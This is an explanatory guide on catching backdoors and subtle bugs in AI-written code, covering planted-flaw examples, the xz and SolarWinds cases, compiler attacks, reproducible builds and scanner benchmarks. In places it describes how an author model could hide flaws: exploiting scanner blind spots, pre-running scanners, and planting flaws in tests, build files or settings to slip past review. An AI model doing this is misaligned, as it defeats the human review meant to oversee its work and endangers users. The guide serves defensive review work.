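# How to catch backdoors and subtle bugs in code written by AI models

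## What a planted flaw is and how a check for it is scored

A planted flaw is a defect that a person or an AI model puts into a computer program on purpose. It may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that gives improper access or power to someone who knows a particular input, or a bug that looks accidental, such as a missing permission check or a limit that is off by one. Security reviewers have long searched for both in code from employees, contractors and strangers on the internet. AI models now write a large share of the code that companies use, and someone still has to decide whether to accept each change (a set of edits to a program). The author model is the model that wrote the code under inspection.

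### Backdoors, triggers and accidental vulnerabilities

*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in code as a hidden feature that a user who knows about it can set off with a specific input, either to gain higher privileges inside the program or to reach resources on the machine it runs on. One example uses sudo, a Unix tool that runs a command as another user after the person types a correct password. An attacker adds two lines to sudo that make one fixed password work for everybody. That password is the trigger, the input or condition that activates a planted flaw. A trigger can also be outside the input, such as the date on the system clock.

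To notice a flaw by running the program, a tester also needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program's behaviour on a given input is right. The simplest oracle treats a crash as a sign that something is wrong. But Kokkonis and colleagues point out that a well-written backdoor should not crash anything. The altered sudo runs the command normally, and a tester has to know that the password was wrong to see that the command should not have run.

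An accidental vulnerability can have the same effect as a backdoor. A programmer who adds a master password for testing and forgets to remove it leaves the same two lines of code as an attacker would. The difference is how the lines got there, which the code itself often doesn't reveal. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a security report from the largest code-hosting site, uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor that passes as an exploitable but hard-to-spot bug, and notes that a good backdoor can be indistinguishable from a normal programming mistake. Investigators therefore look for evidence outside the code. According to the report, the most blatant sign is an attacker gaining the right to edit a project, usually by taking over somebody's account. That sign is missing when the code comes from an author model, because the model already has permission to write it.

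Mistakes are also much more common than malice, at least in code by people. GitHub found that 17% of a random sample of 521 public security advisories concerned explicitly malicious behaviour, mostly in packages that few projects used. Only 0.2% of the alerts it sent to developers concerned such behaviour. These figures come from 2019 and 2020 and are weak evidence about AI authors. Because mistakes are so much more common, a reviewer who finds a bug will usually assume it was accidental. Intent matters less than it might seem when deciding whether to accept a change, since a login that accepts a master password has to be fixed whoever put it there and for whatever reason.

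### Why AI-written code might carry planted flaws

AI models write a large amount of code. Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged (accepted) into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* cites GitHub's figure that AI agents started over 40% of pull requests (changes submitted for acceptance) on the site in September 2026, up from 17% in March. It also reports that merged pull requests rose fourfold over a year.

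All of these numbers come from the companies themselves, and all three sell AI coding tools. Such figures also don't all measure the same thing. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code*, notes that some firms count new code, while others count shipped code or any work in which AI assisted. An outside estimate is much lower. Fortune (2026) cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US developers on GitHub. That study uses code from before 2026 and covers many kinds of projects, so it does not contradict the companies, but it is a reason not to assume their figures apply to software in general.

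A planted flaw could get into AI-written code in several ways without any human programmer wanting it there. Someone might poison the training data with examples that teach the model to write insecure code, which researchers have done successfully in experiments. A model might write worse code in some contexts than in others. Testers have measured this in a released model, although such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it. Or a model might hide a flaw to serve aims of its own. Researchers have got models to hide flaws by instructing or training them to do it, but there is no confirmed public case of a model doing so for its own ends when asked for ordinary production code.

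### The Underhanded C Contest

Programmers once competed to write flaws that could get past a careful reader and still look innocent afterwards. Scott Craver, a computer security researcher at Binghamton University, founded the Underhanded C Contest in 2005 and ran it, with gaps, until 2015. According to the university, he was inspired by a 2004 contest on whether electronic voting machines were secure. Entrants wrote a short C program that did an ordinary job properly but did something malicious under special conditions. Past tasks included miscounting votes and shaving money off financial transactions.

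*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports on the contest's last round. The scoring rules, which Craver posted when the round opened in August 2015, come close to defining a subtle planted flaw. Judges gave more points to shorter and more readable programs, because hiding a bug in clear code is harder, and to bugs that the programmer, if caught, could plausibly pass off as innocent mistakes.

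The 2015 task, drawn from nuclear disarmament, was to write a function that compares a warhead's radiation spectrum with a reference spectrum and returns whether they match, but that could be made to return a match when the nuclear material was missing. More than 40 people or teams entered. Linus Åkesson won with a program of about 60 lines. Two of its files used different sizes for the same type of number, so one part of the program misread the data it received from another. C programmers also make this mistake by accident. Neither file looked odd by itself, and Craver judged that a reader who missed the mismatch would find nothing else in the code even slightly suspicious.

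Craver also sorted the entries by trigger. Some misbehaved on certain input data, and others misbehaved when something changed in the computer running them, such as the system clock or the number of processors. A tester who varies only the input would never trigger the second kind.

The contest shows that such code can exist and that experienced judges found it convincing, but not that hiding a flaw is easy. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How developing and disguising software bugs can help cybersecurity*, Craver said that less than half the entries would fool him in a real inspection, and that many were suspiciously long for the simple task. About a third of the 2015 entries relied on the same quirk of floating-point arithmetic, and most of those missed the shortlist because they assumed too much about the input, lacked an obvious safety check or depended on contrived conditions. The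 entrants were also people, not AI models, and had three months to work on one function. The judges knew that every entry contained a flaw, which ordinary reviewers don't know about the code they review, so the contest can't be used to estimate how often ordinary review would fail.

### The sample program and its three flaws

A small program with known flaws makes it possible to compare one check with another. The sample program is a web service that lets a logged-in customer download invoices, up to 100 a day. Its core, in simplified Python, looks like this, with comments marking the flaws that a reviewer would of course not get:

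```python
DAILY_LIMIT = 100

def log_in(name, password):
    if password == "winter-owl-42":             # flaw A
        return find_user(name)
    return check_password(name, password)

def download_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner != user:
        return refuse("not your invoice")
    return send(user, invoice)

def download_for_printing(user, invoice_id):
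    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)          # flaw B
    return send(user, invoice)

def send(user, invoice):
    if downloads_today(user) > DAILY_LIMIT:     # flaw C
        return refuse("daily limit reached")
    record_download(user)
    return invoice.pdf
```

Flaw A is a hard-coded password that lets anyone who knows it log in as any customer. It has the same form as the sudo example, and its trigger is a single string that nobody would type by chance. The only innocent explanation is a forgotten test login, which Kokkonis and colleagues list as a kind of unintentional backdoor.

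Flaw B is a missing ownership check on one route (an address at which a web service accepts requests). The ordinary download route checks that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it. The print route skips this check, so a customer who requests somebody else's invoice by number gets it. Because the flaw is a missing line, there is no suspicious line to find. An oracle for it has to include the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, which may not be written anywhere in the code. Programmers often forget such checks, so flaw B is very easy to excuse as a mistake.

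Flaw C is a boundary error. The function `downloads_today` counts completed downloads, so a customer who has completed 100 is not yet above 100 and can make a 101st download before being blocked. Replacing `>` with `>=` would fix it. One extra invoice a day does negligible harm, but the same error in a payment limit or a count of login attempts could be harmful. A reader can't tell from that one character whether the error was deliberate.

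### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

A check, whether a scanning tool, a second AI model or a person reading, looks at changes and flags some of them. To score it, one needs a set of changes for which the right answers are already on file. Suppose that a team has 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a planted flaw, and that a check gives these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
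|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Clean changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of flawed changes that the check flags, here 15 / 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean changes that it flags, here 49 / 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are flawed, here 15 / 64, or about 23%.

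One of these numbers alone is of little use for judging a check. A check that flags every change has a detection rate of 100%, but it is useless because its false-alarm rate is also 100%. More than three in four warnings from the check in the table are about clean code, even though its false-alarm rate sounds low, because clean changes far outnumber flawed ones. Precision also falls as flawed changes become rarer, so precision measured on a test set with many flaws does not apply to everyday work, where flaws are less common.

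Before the check, a change drawn at random had a 2% chance of being flawed. Of the 936 changes that passed, 5 are flawed, or about 0.5%. A pass therefore cuts the risk to roughly a quarter of what it was, but doesn't prove that a change is free of flaws.

The table can give a total of 20 flaws only because somebody knows where they are, usually from having planted them for the test, which is called seeding. In a company's real code nobody knows the total, so the detection rate can't be computed directly. The scorer also has to decide beforehand what counts as a detection. If a tool flags the change that contains flaw B but complains only about a variable name, the table records a hit even though the reviewer has learned nothing about the missing ownership check.

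### Why no check can be perfect

No procedure can take any program and always determine correctly whether it hides a backdoor. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No general method can determine correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

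In outline, the argument for backdoors starts by supposing that a perfect checker exists. For any program P, we could change the login in a clean copy of the invoice service so that one particular wrong password makes the service run P and let the visitor in once P finishes. This creates a backdoor if P eventually finishes, but not if P runs forever, because the password then never lets anyone in. We could therefore use the checker's answer to determine whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

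The theorem rules out only a single method that is right about all programs. In principle, one could go through every possible state of a real computer, because its memory is finite, but there are far too many states for this to help. A tester can still settle a definite question about one program. To find flaw C, for example, it is enough to request 101 invoices in a day and see what happens. Tools can also report "possibly" when they cannot decide, which produces some false alarms but fewer misses. The theorem has no bearing on intent, which is a fact about whoever wrote the program and not about what the program does.

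A reviewer can therefore have only a set of imperfect checks. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) likewise argues from practice that each detection algorithm has its own strengths and weaknesses, so finding various types of backdoors takes several of them, and even then some warnings will be false and an attacker may still get through.

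## Deciding what has to be inspected

A check covers only the files it is given, so an inspector first has to decide which files to inspect. The core of the invoice service fits in one source file, but the service customers use also depends on the tests it had to pass, its packaging scripts, the server settings, the libraries it loads and the Python interpreter. An author model that can write to any of these can plant a flaw there and leave the source file clean.

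### Flaws outside the source files

An author model that writes both the code and its tests can write a test that expects the wrong result. If a test for the invoice service expects the 101st download to succeed, code with flaw C passes, and the test fails once someone fixes the flaw. The model could also delete a test or mark it as skipped. The inspector can guard against this by running the pre-change tests on the new code and reading every edit to a test as carefully as an edit to the program.

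Configuration files hold settings such as addresses, limits and switches for optional features. If the daily limit were in such a file, changing it from 100 to 100,000 would effectively remove it without any change to the code. Settings also often differ between the test machine and the live service, so tests can pass with settings that customers never get. The inspector therefore needs the settings used by the live service, not just those in the repository (the shared store of a project's files and their history).

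Build scripts turn source files into the finished program. They can copy, replace or download files, so the finished program may contain code that isn't in any source file. Test data can hide such code because it often includes compressed files or images that people can't read. The inspector should read build scripts as code, ask for a readable script that generates each binary test file, and prevent the build from accessing test data.

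### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-known attack of this kind, on xz Utils, combined a build script with test data. xz Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is on most Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021. During 2022 the maintainer, Lasse Collin, received emails under several other names, probably invented, complaining that the project was slow and pressing him to share control. He answered that xz was an unpaid hobby project. By the end of that year Jia Tan could add code directly, and from March 2023 also published releases.

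On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added binary test files to the repository that contained most of the backdoor in scrambled form. The folder already held many deliberately damaged compressed files, and an old note there explained that many of them were handmade, so they had no readable source. Even then, a reviewer could have found that no test in that version used the new files, as Freund (2024) noted in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

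The code that activated the backdoor was only in the release files. Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 the next day, and the archive that Linux distributions downloaded contained an altered build file. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that an entry in the repository's list of ignored files kept this file out of the repository. During the build, the altered file extracted the hidden code from the test data and linked it into liblzma. An extra build file was not suspicious by itself, because projects like xz routinely add some to their releases. Even comparing the file with its standard version might not have exposed the backdoor. *The xz attack shell script* (2024) calls the altered lines "fairly plausible", and the file also had a new version number and copyright year.

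The finished backdoor let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. It worked through OpenSSH, the usual program for remote login. OpenSSH doesn't itself use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library indirectly. The build file added the backdoor only during builds of Debian or RPM packages (the two main Linux package formats) on a common type of processor, so an inspector who compiled xz in some other way would have got a clean library.

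Andres Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on his Debian machines were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. After others reported Valgrind errors earlier in March, Jia Tan had published a false fix and then replaced the test files, with a harmless-sounding explanation. Freund traced the slowdown to liblzma and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached development and test versions of Debian and Fedora. Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, later wrote that the attack affected very few systems, but it still had every one of its own machines that contained the affected versions reinstalled.

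Reading all the C code in the xz repository would not have revealed the backdoor. An inspector would have had to compare the release archive with the repository and explain every difference, or build from the repository instead, as Arch Linux started doing on 28 March. Restricting the build would also have worked. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that separates the phases of a build, which prevents the hidden code from getting into liblzma.

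Reviewers can also compare the compiled program with an earlier version. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had AI models summarise the differences between a clean and a backdoored version of liblzma and judge whether they were malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged them malicious, while the smaller GPT-5 mini judged them harmless based on its own summaries. This is only one case, and the backdoor was already famous, so the models may have learned about it in training.

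### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

The compiler, which translates source code into a program the machine can run, can add a flaw even when every file in the release matches the repository. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how he first changed a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the system's login command, the resulting program also accepted a password he knew. This is flaw A again, except that the login command's source stays clean. Anyone who read the compiler's source would still have seen the change.

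The next step removed that evidence. The C compiler is written in C, so each new copy is built with an existing one. Thompson added a second change that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the result. He could then compile this version once, install it and delete both changes from the source. The clean source would still produce a corrupted compiler every time, so reading source code could not reveal the problem. Thompson noted that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could be corrupted in the same way.

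Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a test for this, from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, s its published source and T a second compiler that the inspector trusts. Write c(s, T) for the program that comes out when T compiles s. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be a compiler built from s by another copy of itself, and the test goes as follows:

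1. Compile s with A. The result should equal A bit for bit. If it doesn't, the inspector has not recreated the original build conditions and can't go on. A corrupted compiler also passes this step, since it reproduces itself.
2. Compile s with T to get X = c(s, T). X and A will usually consist of different machine code, because T translates in its own way, but both should behave as s describes.
3. Compile s again, this time with X, to get Y = c(s, X). If A is honest, X and A translate the same source in the same way, so Y should be identical to A.
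4. Compare Y with A bit for bit. If they match, A corresponds to its source. If A contains Thompson's changes, Y lacks them and the two files differ.

If the compiler that built A has different source code, p, the inspector compiles p in the second step, and the test becomes A = c(s, c(p, T)).

The proof assumes, among other things, that T can compile the source correctly and that the compiler that s describes always gives the same output for the same input. T may contain a backdoor as long as the backdoor doesn't affect these compilations. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both A and T, and *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* points out that the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler. A match shows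 that people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source, but the compiler could still be harmful.

Most teams that use AI-written code won't need to run this test. It is easier to keep the author model away from the build machine and to install the compiler or interpreter from an outside supplier. The test is worthwhile if the author model worked on the compiler, or if the team has reason to doubt the supplier.

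### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild a program and compare the result with the copy that users download. The Reproducible Builds (2026) project promotes this because people can inspect the source of free software but usually install a compiled version, and a flaw can enter between the two. If several independent parties get the same file, an attacker would have had to tamper with all their builds in the same way.

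Reproducible builds are now practical on a large scale. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that between 69% and 91% of packages in Nix, another software collection, were reproducible from 2017 to 2023. About 15% of the failures came from build dates embedded in the files. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that new packages that can't be reproduced and updates that break reproducibility may no longer enter the version under test. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that there would be exceptions. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, over 98% of builds for the coming release were already reproducible.

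Reproducibility alone would probably not have exposed the xz backdoor. The distributions treated the release archive as the source, so a rebuild from that archive would have included the backdoor too. Comparing a rebuild with the distributed binary is useful only if the rebuild starts from the files that the inspector has read.

### Dependencies that an AI model adds

A dependency is other people's code that a program loads, usually from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. An author model could add a dependency with a known weakness, or choose an old version of a good one. It can also cause harm accidentally by naming a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and run code on the machine of anyone who installs the package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

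In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models in April 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. A study of 2024 models had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the worst models have improved while the best have hardly changed. All five models invented 104 of the same names, and an attacker who registered one could reach users of several AI companies at once. Such registrations seem to be rare so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The experiment did not cover coding agents that can look packages up, which may invent fewer names.

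Checking whether a package exists is not enough. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A second program classified them as lookalikes using the name and registry data, so some may be false alarms. Existence checks also cause false alarms, because the name Python code imports can differ from the package's name. A person should therefore confirm that each new package is the intended project and that the program needs it.

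### Preparing the code for inspection

Five steps make the later checks easier and close most of these gaps. They are based on cases like xz and on ordinary engineering practice, not on experiments with planted flaws.

1. Write down what the program must do before the author model starts. For the invoice service, three rules are enough: only the customer's own password logs that customer in, no route gives out another customer's invoice, and the service refuses the 101st download of a day. Flaws A, B and C each break one of these rules, and without the rules a reviewer would have to guess what the code should do. They also give somebody else a basis for writing tests. The cost is time at the start, and a rule that nobody thought of will still be missing.

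2. Ask for small changes with one purpose each. If a change is supposed to correct a date format, an edit to the print route stands out. The cost is more reviews and more waiting. A flaw can also depend on two changes that look fine separately, like the two files in the winning entry of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, so somebody should sometimes read the combined result.

3. Give the tests, build files and live settings to an owner other than the author model, and have the repository refuse changes to them without that person's approval. In 2023 Jia Tan redirected bug reports from Google's automated testing service for open-source projects and switched off, in that service's builds, a feature that the backdoor later used. The second edit may have been innocent, but an independent owner could have asked about both. The cost is that a person has to update the tests whenever the program's behaviour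 is meant to change.

4. Pin the dependencies, which means recording the exact version of each package and a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. The build then can't silently pick up a different file. Pinning a bad package only preserves it, so the owner has to approve each package first. Security fixes also stop arriving automatically, and somebody has to install them.

5. Rebuild the program on a clean machine that the author model can't write to. Start from the inspected repository and the pinned packages, use the same build settings as for the real release, and block other downloads. Then compare the result with any file that the author model supplied, and release only the rebuilt one. Even a Python service needs this step, because the package that goes onto the server is the product of a build. The cost is machine time and, at first, the work of removing embedded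 dates and other harmless differences that would hide a real one.

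## Scanning the code with static analysis

Static analysis tools, usually called scanners, examine code without running it. They are a sensible first check on a change because they are fast and inexpensive and can cover every file. Three come up repeatedly in the research: Semgrep, which has a free edition; Bandit, a small scanner for Python; and CodeQL, which belongs to GitHub. Most of their rules are meant to catch mistakes that programmers keep making, so good results on accidental flaws don't show that a scanner would catch a flaw that the model writing the code is trying to hide.

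### From pattern rules to taint analysis

A scanner turns the source code into a tree in which every call, comparison and assignment is a node. A pattern rule describes a piece of this tree, such as a call to an outdated encryption function, and the scanner reports every match. Unlike a text search, this doesn't mistake comments for code. Bandit and many Semgrep rules work this way.

Pattern rules suit code that is bad wherever it appears. But a database command is dangerous only if a stranger can influence its text, and a single line rarely shows whether that is possible. Taint analysis therefore follows data through the program. It needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, a list of sinks, where such data can do harm, and usually a list of sanitisers, which are functions that make data safe. Suppose that the invoice service also had a search page:

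```python
def search_invoices(request):
    text = request.args["customer"]
    name = text.strip()
    query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

Here `request.args` holds what the visitor typed, so it is a source. `db.execute` sends a command to the database and is a sink. The analysis keeps a set of tainted variables, meaning variables that may hold untrusted data, and follows four rules:

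- In an assignment, the variable on the left becomes tainted if the right side reads a source or a tainted variable. Otherwise it becomes clean.
- A value that comes out of a listed sanitiser is clean.
- Where two branches of the program meet, a variable is tainted if it was tainted on either branch.
- A call that passes a tainted value to a sink produces an alarm.

Anyone can apply these rules to the search page by hand:

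| Line | Reason | Tainted variables afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `text = request.args[...]` | reads a source | `text` |
| `name = text.strip()` | reads `text`, and `strip` only removes spaces | `text`, `name` |
| `query = "SELECT ..." + name + "'"` | reads `name` | `text`, `name`, `query` |
| `db.execute(query)` | passes a tainted value to a sink | alarm |

The alarm is correct, because a visitor who types a quotation mark can end the customer's name early and add database commands after it. This attack is known as SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the name to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the name as part of a command.

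GitHub explains CodeQL with the same example, a flow from a web request into a SQL statement. CodeQL builds a database that describes the whole program and then runs queries on it, so it can follow a value through many functions and files. Its alarms can include every step from source to sink. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) includes one such trace, which a reviewer can check in the same way as the table above.

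### Where false alarms and misses come from

Taint analysis errs on the side of caution. If it can't tell whether untrusted data reaches a sink, it assumes that the data does, which specialists call over-approximation. Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of small Java programs for testing scanners. In Python, and shortened, it amounts to this:

```python
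values = ["safe", text, "moresafe"]
values.pop(0)
name = values[1]
```

The visitor's text starts in the middle of the list. The second line removes the first item, which leaves the text at position 0 and `"moresafe"` at position 1. The variable `name` is therefore always `"moresafe"`, and the visitor can't influence the query. CodeQL still reports SQL injection, because untrusted data went into the list and a value from the list reached the database. To avoid this false alarm, it would have to track the position of every item in the list.

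Such alarms take a lot of time to check. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms from an in-house scanner at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Of these, 328 were false, and the researchers put the actual share of false alarms above 90% once they counted records they had left out because part of the code was missing. Tencent's staff said that checking one alarm took about ten minutes. A second reviewer rechecks every alarm that the first considers false.

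The fixed lists of sources and sinks cause misses. If a company sends database commands through its own function, and the scanner neither has that function's code nor lists it as a sink, the scanner raises no alarm, however dangerous the command. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) names such lists as a cause of both misses and false alarms. The analysis also marks dangerous data as clean when the data passes through a listed sanitiser that doesn't give protection in that particular place. A team can close the gaps it knows about by adding its own functions to the lists and removing sanitisers that don't fit its program.

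Accidental flaws fall into these gaps largely by chance, but an author model that is trying to hide a flaw can aim for them. Many scanner rules are public and may have been in the model's training data, and a coding agent with access to a terminal can often run the scanner itself before handing over its work.

### The three flaws in the sample program

Bandit has a stock rule that can find flaw A, the hard-coded password, by reporting comparisons between a fixed string and a variable whose name suggests a password. The rule relies on how the line looks, so an author that knew the rule could write an equivalent flaw that doesn't match it. Stringer, a specialised static tool, searches compiled programs for comparisons with fixed data that control access to otherwise unused code. A better rule for this service would be based on the requirement that only a customer's own password logs that customer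 in. It would report any path on which `log_in` returns a customer without going through `check_password`. This would catch flaw A whatever form the password took, but not a flaw inside `check_password`.

No stock rule is likely to find flaw B, because every line of the print route is harmless by itself. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorisation checks among the things that pattern rules cannot detect. A general rule can't include the fact that an invoice belongs to one customer, but the team knows this and can write a rule of its own. In Semgrep's format it could look like this:

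```yaml
rules:
  - id: invoice-sent-without-owner-check
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This function sends an invoice without checking its owner.
    patterns:
      - pattern: |
          $INVOICE = load_invoice(...)
          ...
          return send($USER, $INVOICE)
      - pattern-not: |
          $INVOICE = load_invoice(...)
          ...
          if $INVOICE.owner != $USER:
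              return refuse(...)
          ...
          return send($USER, $INVOICE)
```

`$INVOICE` and `$USER` stand for any variable names, and three dots on a line of their own stand for any lines in between. The part under `pattern` matches functions that load an invoice and then send it. The part under `pattern-not` excludes those that first refuse requests from anyone but the owner, which leaves `download_for_printing`. The rule would also catch a future route where somebody forgets the check or deliberately leaves it out.

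The scanner would raise a false alarm on a route that checks the owner in a separate function, and it would miss a route that gets its invoices without calling `load_invoice`. The team could reduce both problems by putting the ownership check inside `load_invoice` and having the scanner report any other code that reads invoices.

Custom rules take time to write, but there is some evidence that they are worth the effort. The security company Trail of Bits (2023) published CodeQL queries for Go and C and said the queries had found critical issues that the standard ones would have missed. The company was reporting on its own work, and the queries looked for ordinary mistakes, such as misused cryptography.

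Flaw C doesn't break any rule, because using `>` to compare a count with a limit is normal. Whether it is correct here depends on whether `downloads_today` already includes the current download. A custom rule could require `>=` wherever `DAILY_LIMIT` appears, but anyone who thought to write that rule would already have found the flaw. At most, a scanner can list all comparisons with a limit so that a person can check them.

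### Microsoft's hunt for the SolarWinds implant

Scanners have also helped investigators search for deliberate flaws when they already had an example. In December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that attackers had put a backdoor into Orion, a network-monitoring product that SolarWinds sold to many organisations, including the US government. Microsoft found that intruders had used some of its internal accounts to view source code. It used CodeQL to check whether anyone had put similar code into its products, and published several of the queries in early 2021.

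Microsoft used two kinds of query. Syntactic queries looked for names and fixed values from the implant, the code that the attackers had inserted into Orion. *Microsoft's Tools to Fight Solorigate Attack Are Now Open Source* (Ramel, 2021) lists queries for method names, text values and hashes (short codes computed from longer data). These queries reported code only when the number of matches passed a threshold. Syntactic queries are quick to write and run, but an attacker can defeat them by changing the names.

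Semantic queries looked for what the implant did. One searched for code that turned the names of running programs into hashes, another for a modified version of a known hash function, and a third for a possible "time bomb", which is code that waits before it acts. These queries still work after an attacker renames everything, but they are harder to write and take more computing time. By using both kinds of query, Microsoft could find an implant if the attacker had changed either the names or the techniques, but might miss it if the attacker had changed both.

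Microsoft had a person review every match, because harmless programs also hash names and wait before acting. The queries might also miss another implant if the same attackers had written it differently. Microsoft concluded that nobody had altered its code, but it based this conclusion on a wider investigation that also covered its build machines and finished programs.

The queries also had to run on the right code. According to GitHub, the SolarWinds malware waited for Microsoft's build program to start and inserted the implant during the build, so the repository contained no trace of it. GitHub therefore advised organisations to create the CodeQL database on the build server they suspected, because CodeQL records the code that the compiler receives. A database created on a clean machine would not have contained the implant, so a team that rebuilds its releases on a clean machine should still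 scan the suspect server if it wants to find out what happened there.

The hunt is a good model for searching code after an implant has been found, but a weaker guide to checking new code. Microsoft knew what one implant looked like and searched thousands of projects for similar code. A reviewer checking a new change from an author model usually has no such example, but queries for general patterns, such as unexplained delays, can still find code that deserves a closer look.

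### How many flaws scanners find

Most evidence about scanners comes from tests with known flaws that nobody tried to disguise. Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, ran 15 scanners on 26 small Python web applications with about 20,000 lines of code in total. They labelled 676 vulnerabilities by hand, along with 120 decoys, which look dangerous but are safe. A report counted as a hit if it gave the right file, an acceptable type of flaw and a line within ten lines of the right place. These are some of the results:

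| Scanner | Type | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | rules | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Snyk Code | rules | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| SonarQube | rules | 6.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general language model | 49.8% | 78.5% |
| Kolega.Dev | specialised scanner with a language model | 80.9% | 38.8% |

The rule-based tools did poorly even on SQL injection, the textbook case for taint analysis. They found 32% of those flaws, while the general language models found 95%.

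Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, which sells the winning scanner. They ranked the scanners by a score that gives the detection rate nine times as much weight as precision. With equal weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first and their company's scanner sixth. They published their labels, the scanners' reports and the scoring program, so others can check the results. The test may also have favoured language models, because every tool ran with its default settings and the models may have seen these public applications in training. The applications exist to teach security, and their programmers put the flaws in on purpose, but for students to find.

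Rule-based scanning did even worse in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a study by Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues at two Berlin universities, who were not selling a scanner. The study used four plugins for WordPress, a program that runs a large share of the world's websites. Each plugin had one known flaw that outsiders could exploit without logging in. Semgrep's free edition, with three of its free rule sets, found none of the four flaws and reported 19 other issues.

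The researchers also gave the plugins to six language models, with five different instructions and three runs each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found three of the flaws at least once and succeeded in 63% of its 60 attempts. Some of the instructions named the type of flaw to look for, which made the task easier. No model found the fourth flaw in 90 attempts. That plugin made the visitor's text safe, but a later step changed it in a way that undid the protection. Models that examined the line concluded that the text was safe, the same error a scanner makes when it trusts a sanitiser too much. Four flaws are too few for a precise comparison, and the researchers did not check how many of the models' more than 1,600 findings were real.

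Studies of other programming languages also show how much the choice of test matters. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared three static analysis tools with three language models on ten tiny C# projects containing 63 flaws. It scored each tool and model by F1, or 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if precision P and detection rate R are both high. SonarQube scored 0.26, CodeQL 0.39 and Snyk Code 0.55, while the language models scored between 0.75 and 0.80. Each project fit into a single request to a model, but real programs are often too long for that.

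Rules did much better in a test on Java. Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026), in *QASecClaw*, ran Semgrep on all 2,740 programs of the OWASP Benchmark, of which 1,415 are vulnerable. It flagged 90% of the vulnerable programs, but also 42% of the safe ones. Each program is a short, artificial test case for one common type of flaw, which is the kind of case rules are written for. The same scanner can therefore score 90%, 17.5% or zero depending on the test, so a vendor's figure means little unless you know which test produced it.

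The most relevant figures for AI-written code come from Lunghi and colleagues, who had three models write Python programs. On a set of 140 tasks based on common security weaknesses, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4% to 6% of those insecure programs. On another set, where an AI judge decided which programs were insecure, the two scanners flagged between 80% and 94% of the insecure ones, but that set included only tasks whose solutions had triggered a scanner.

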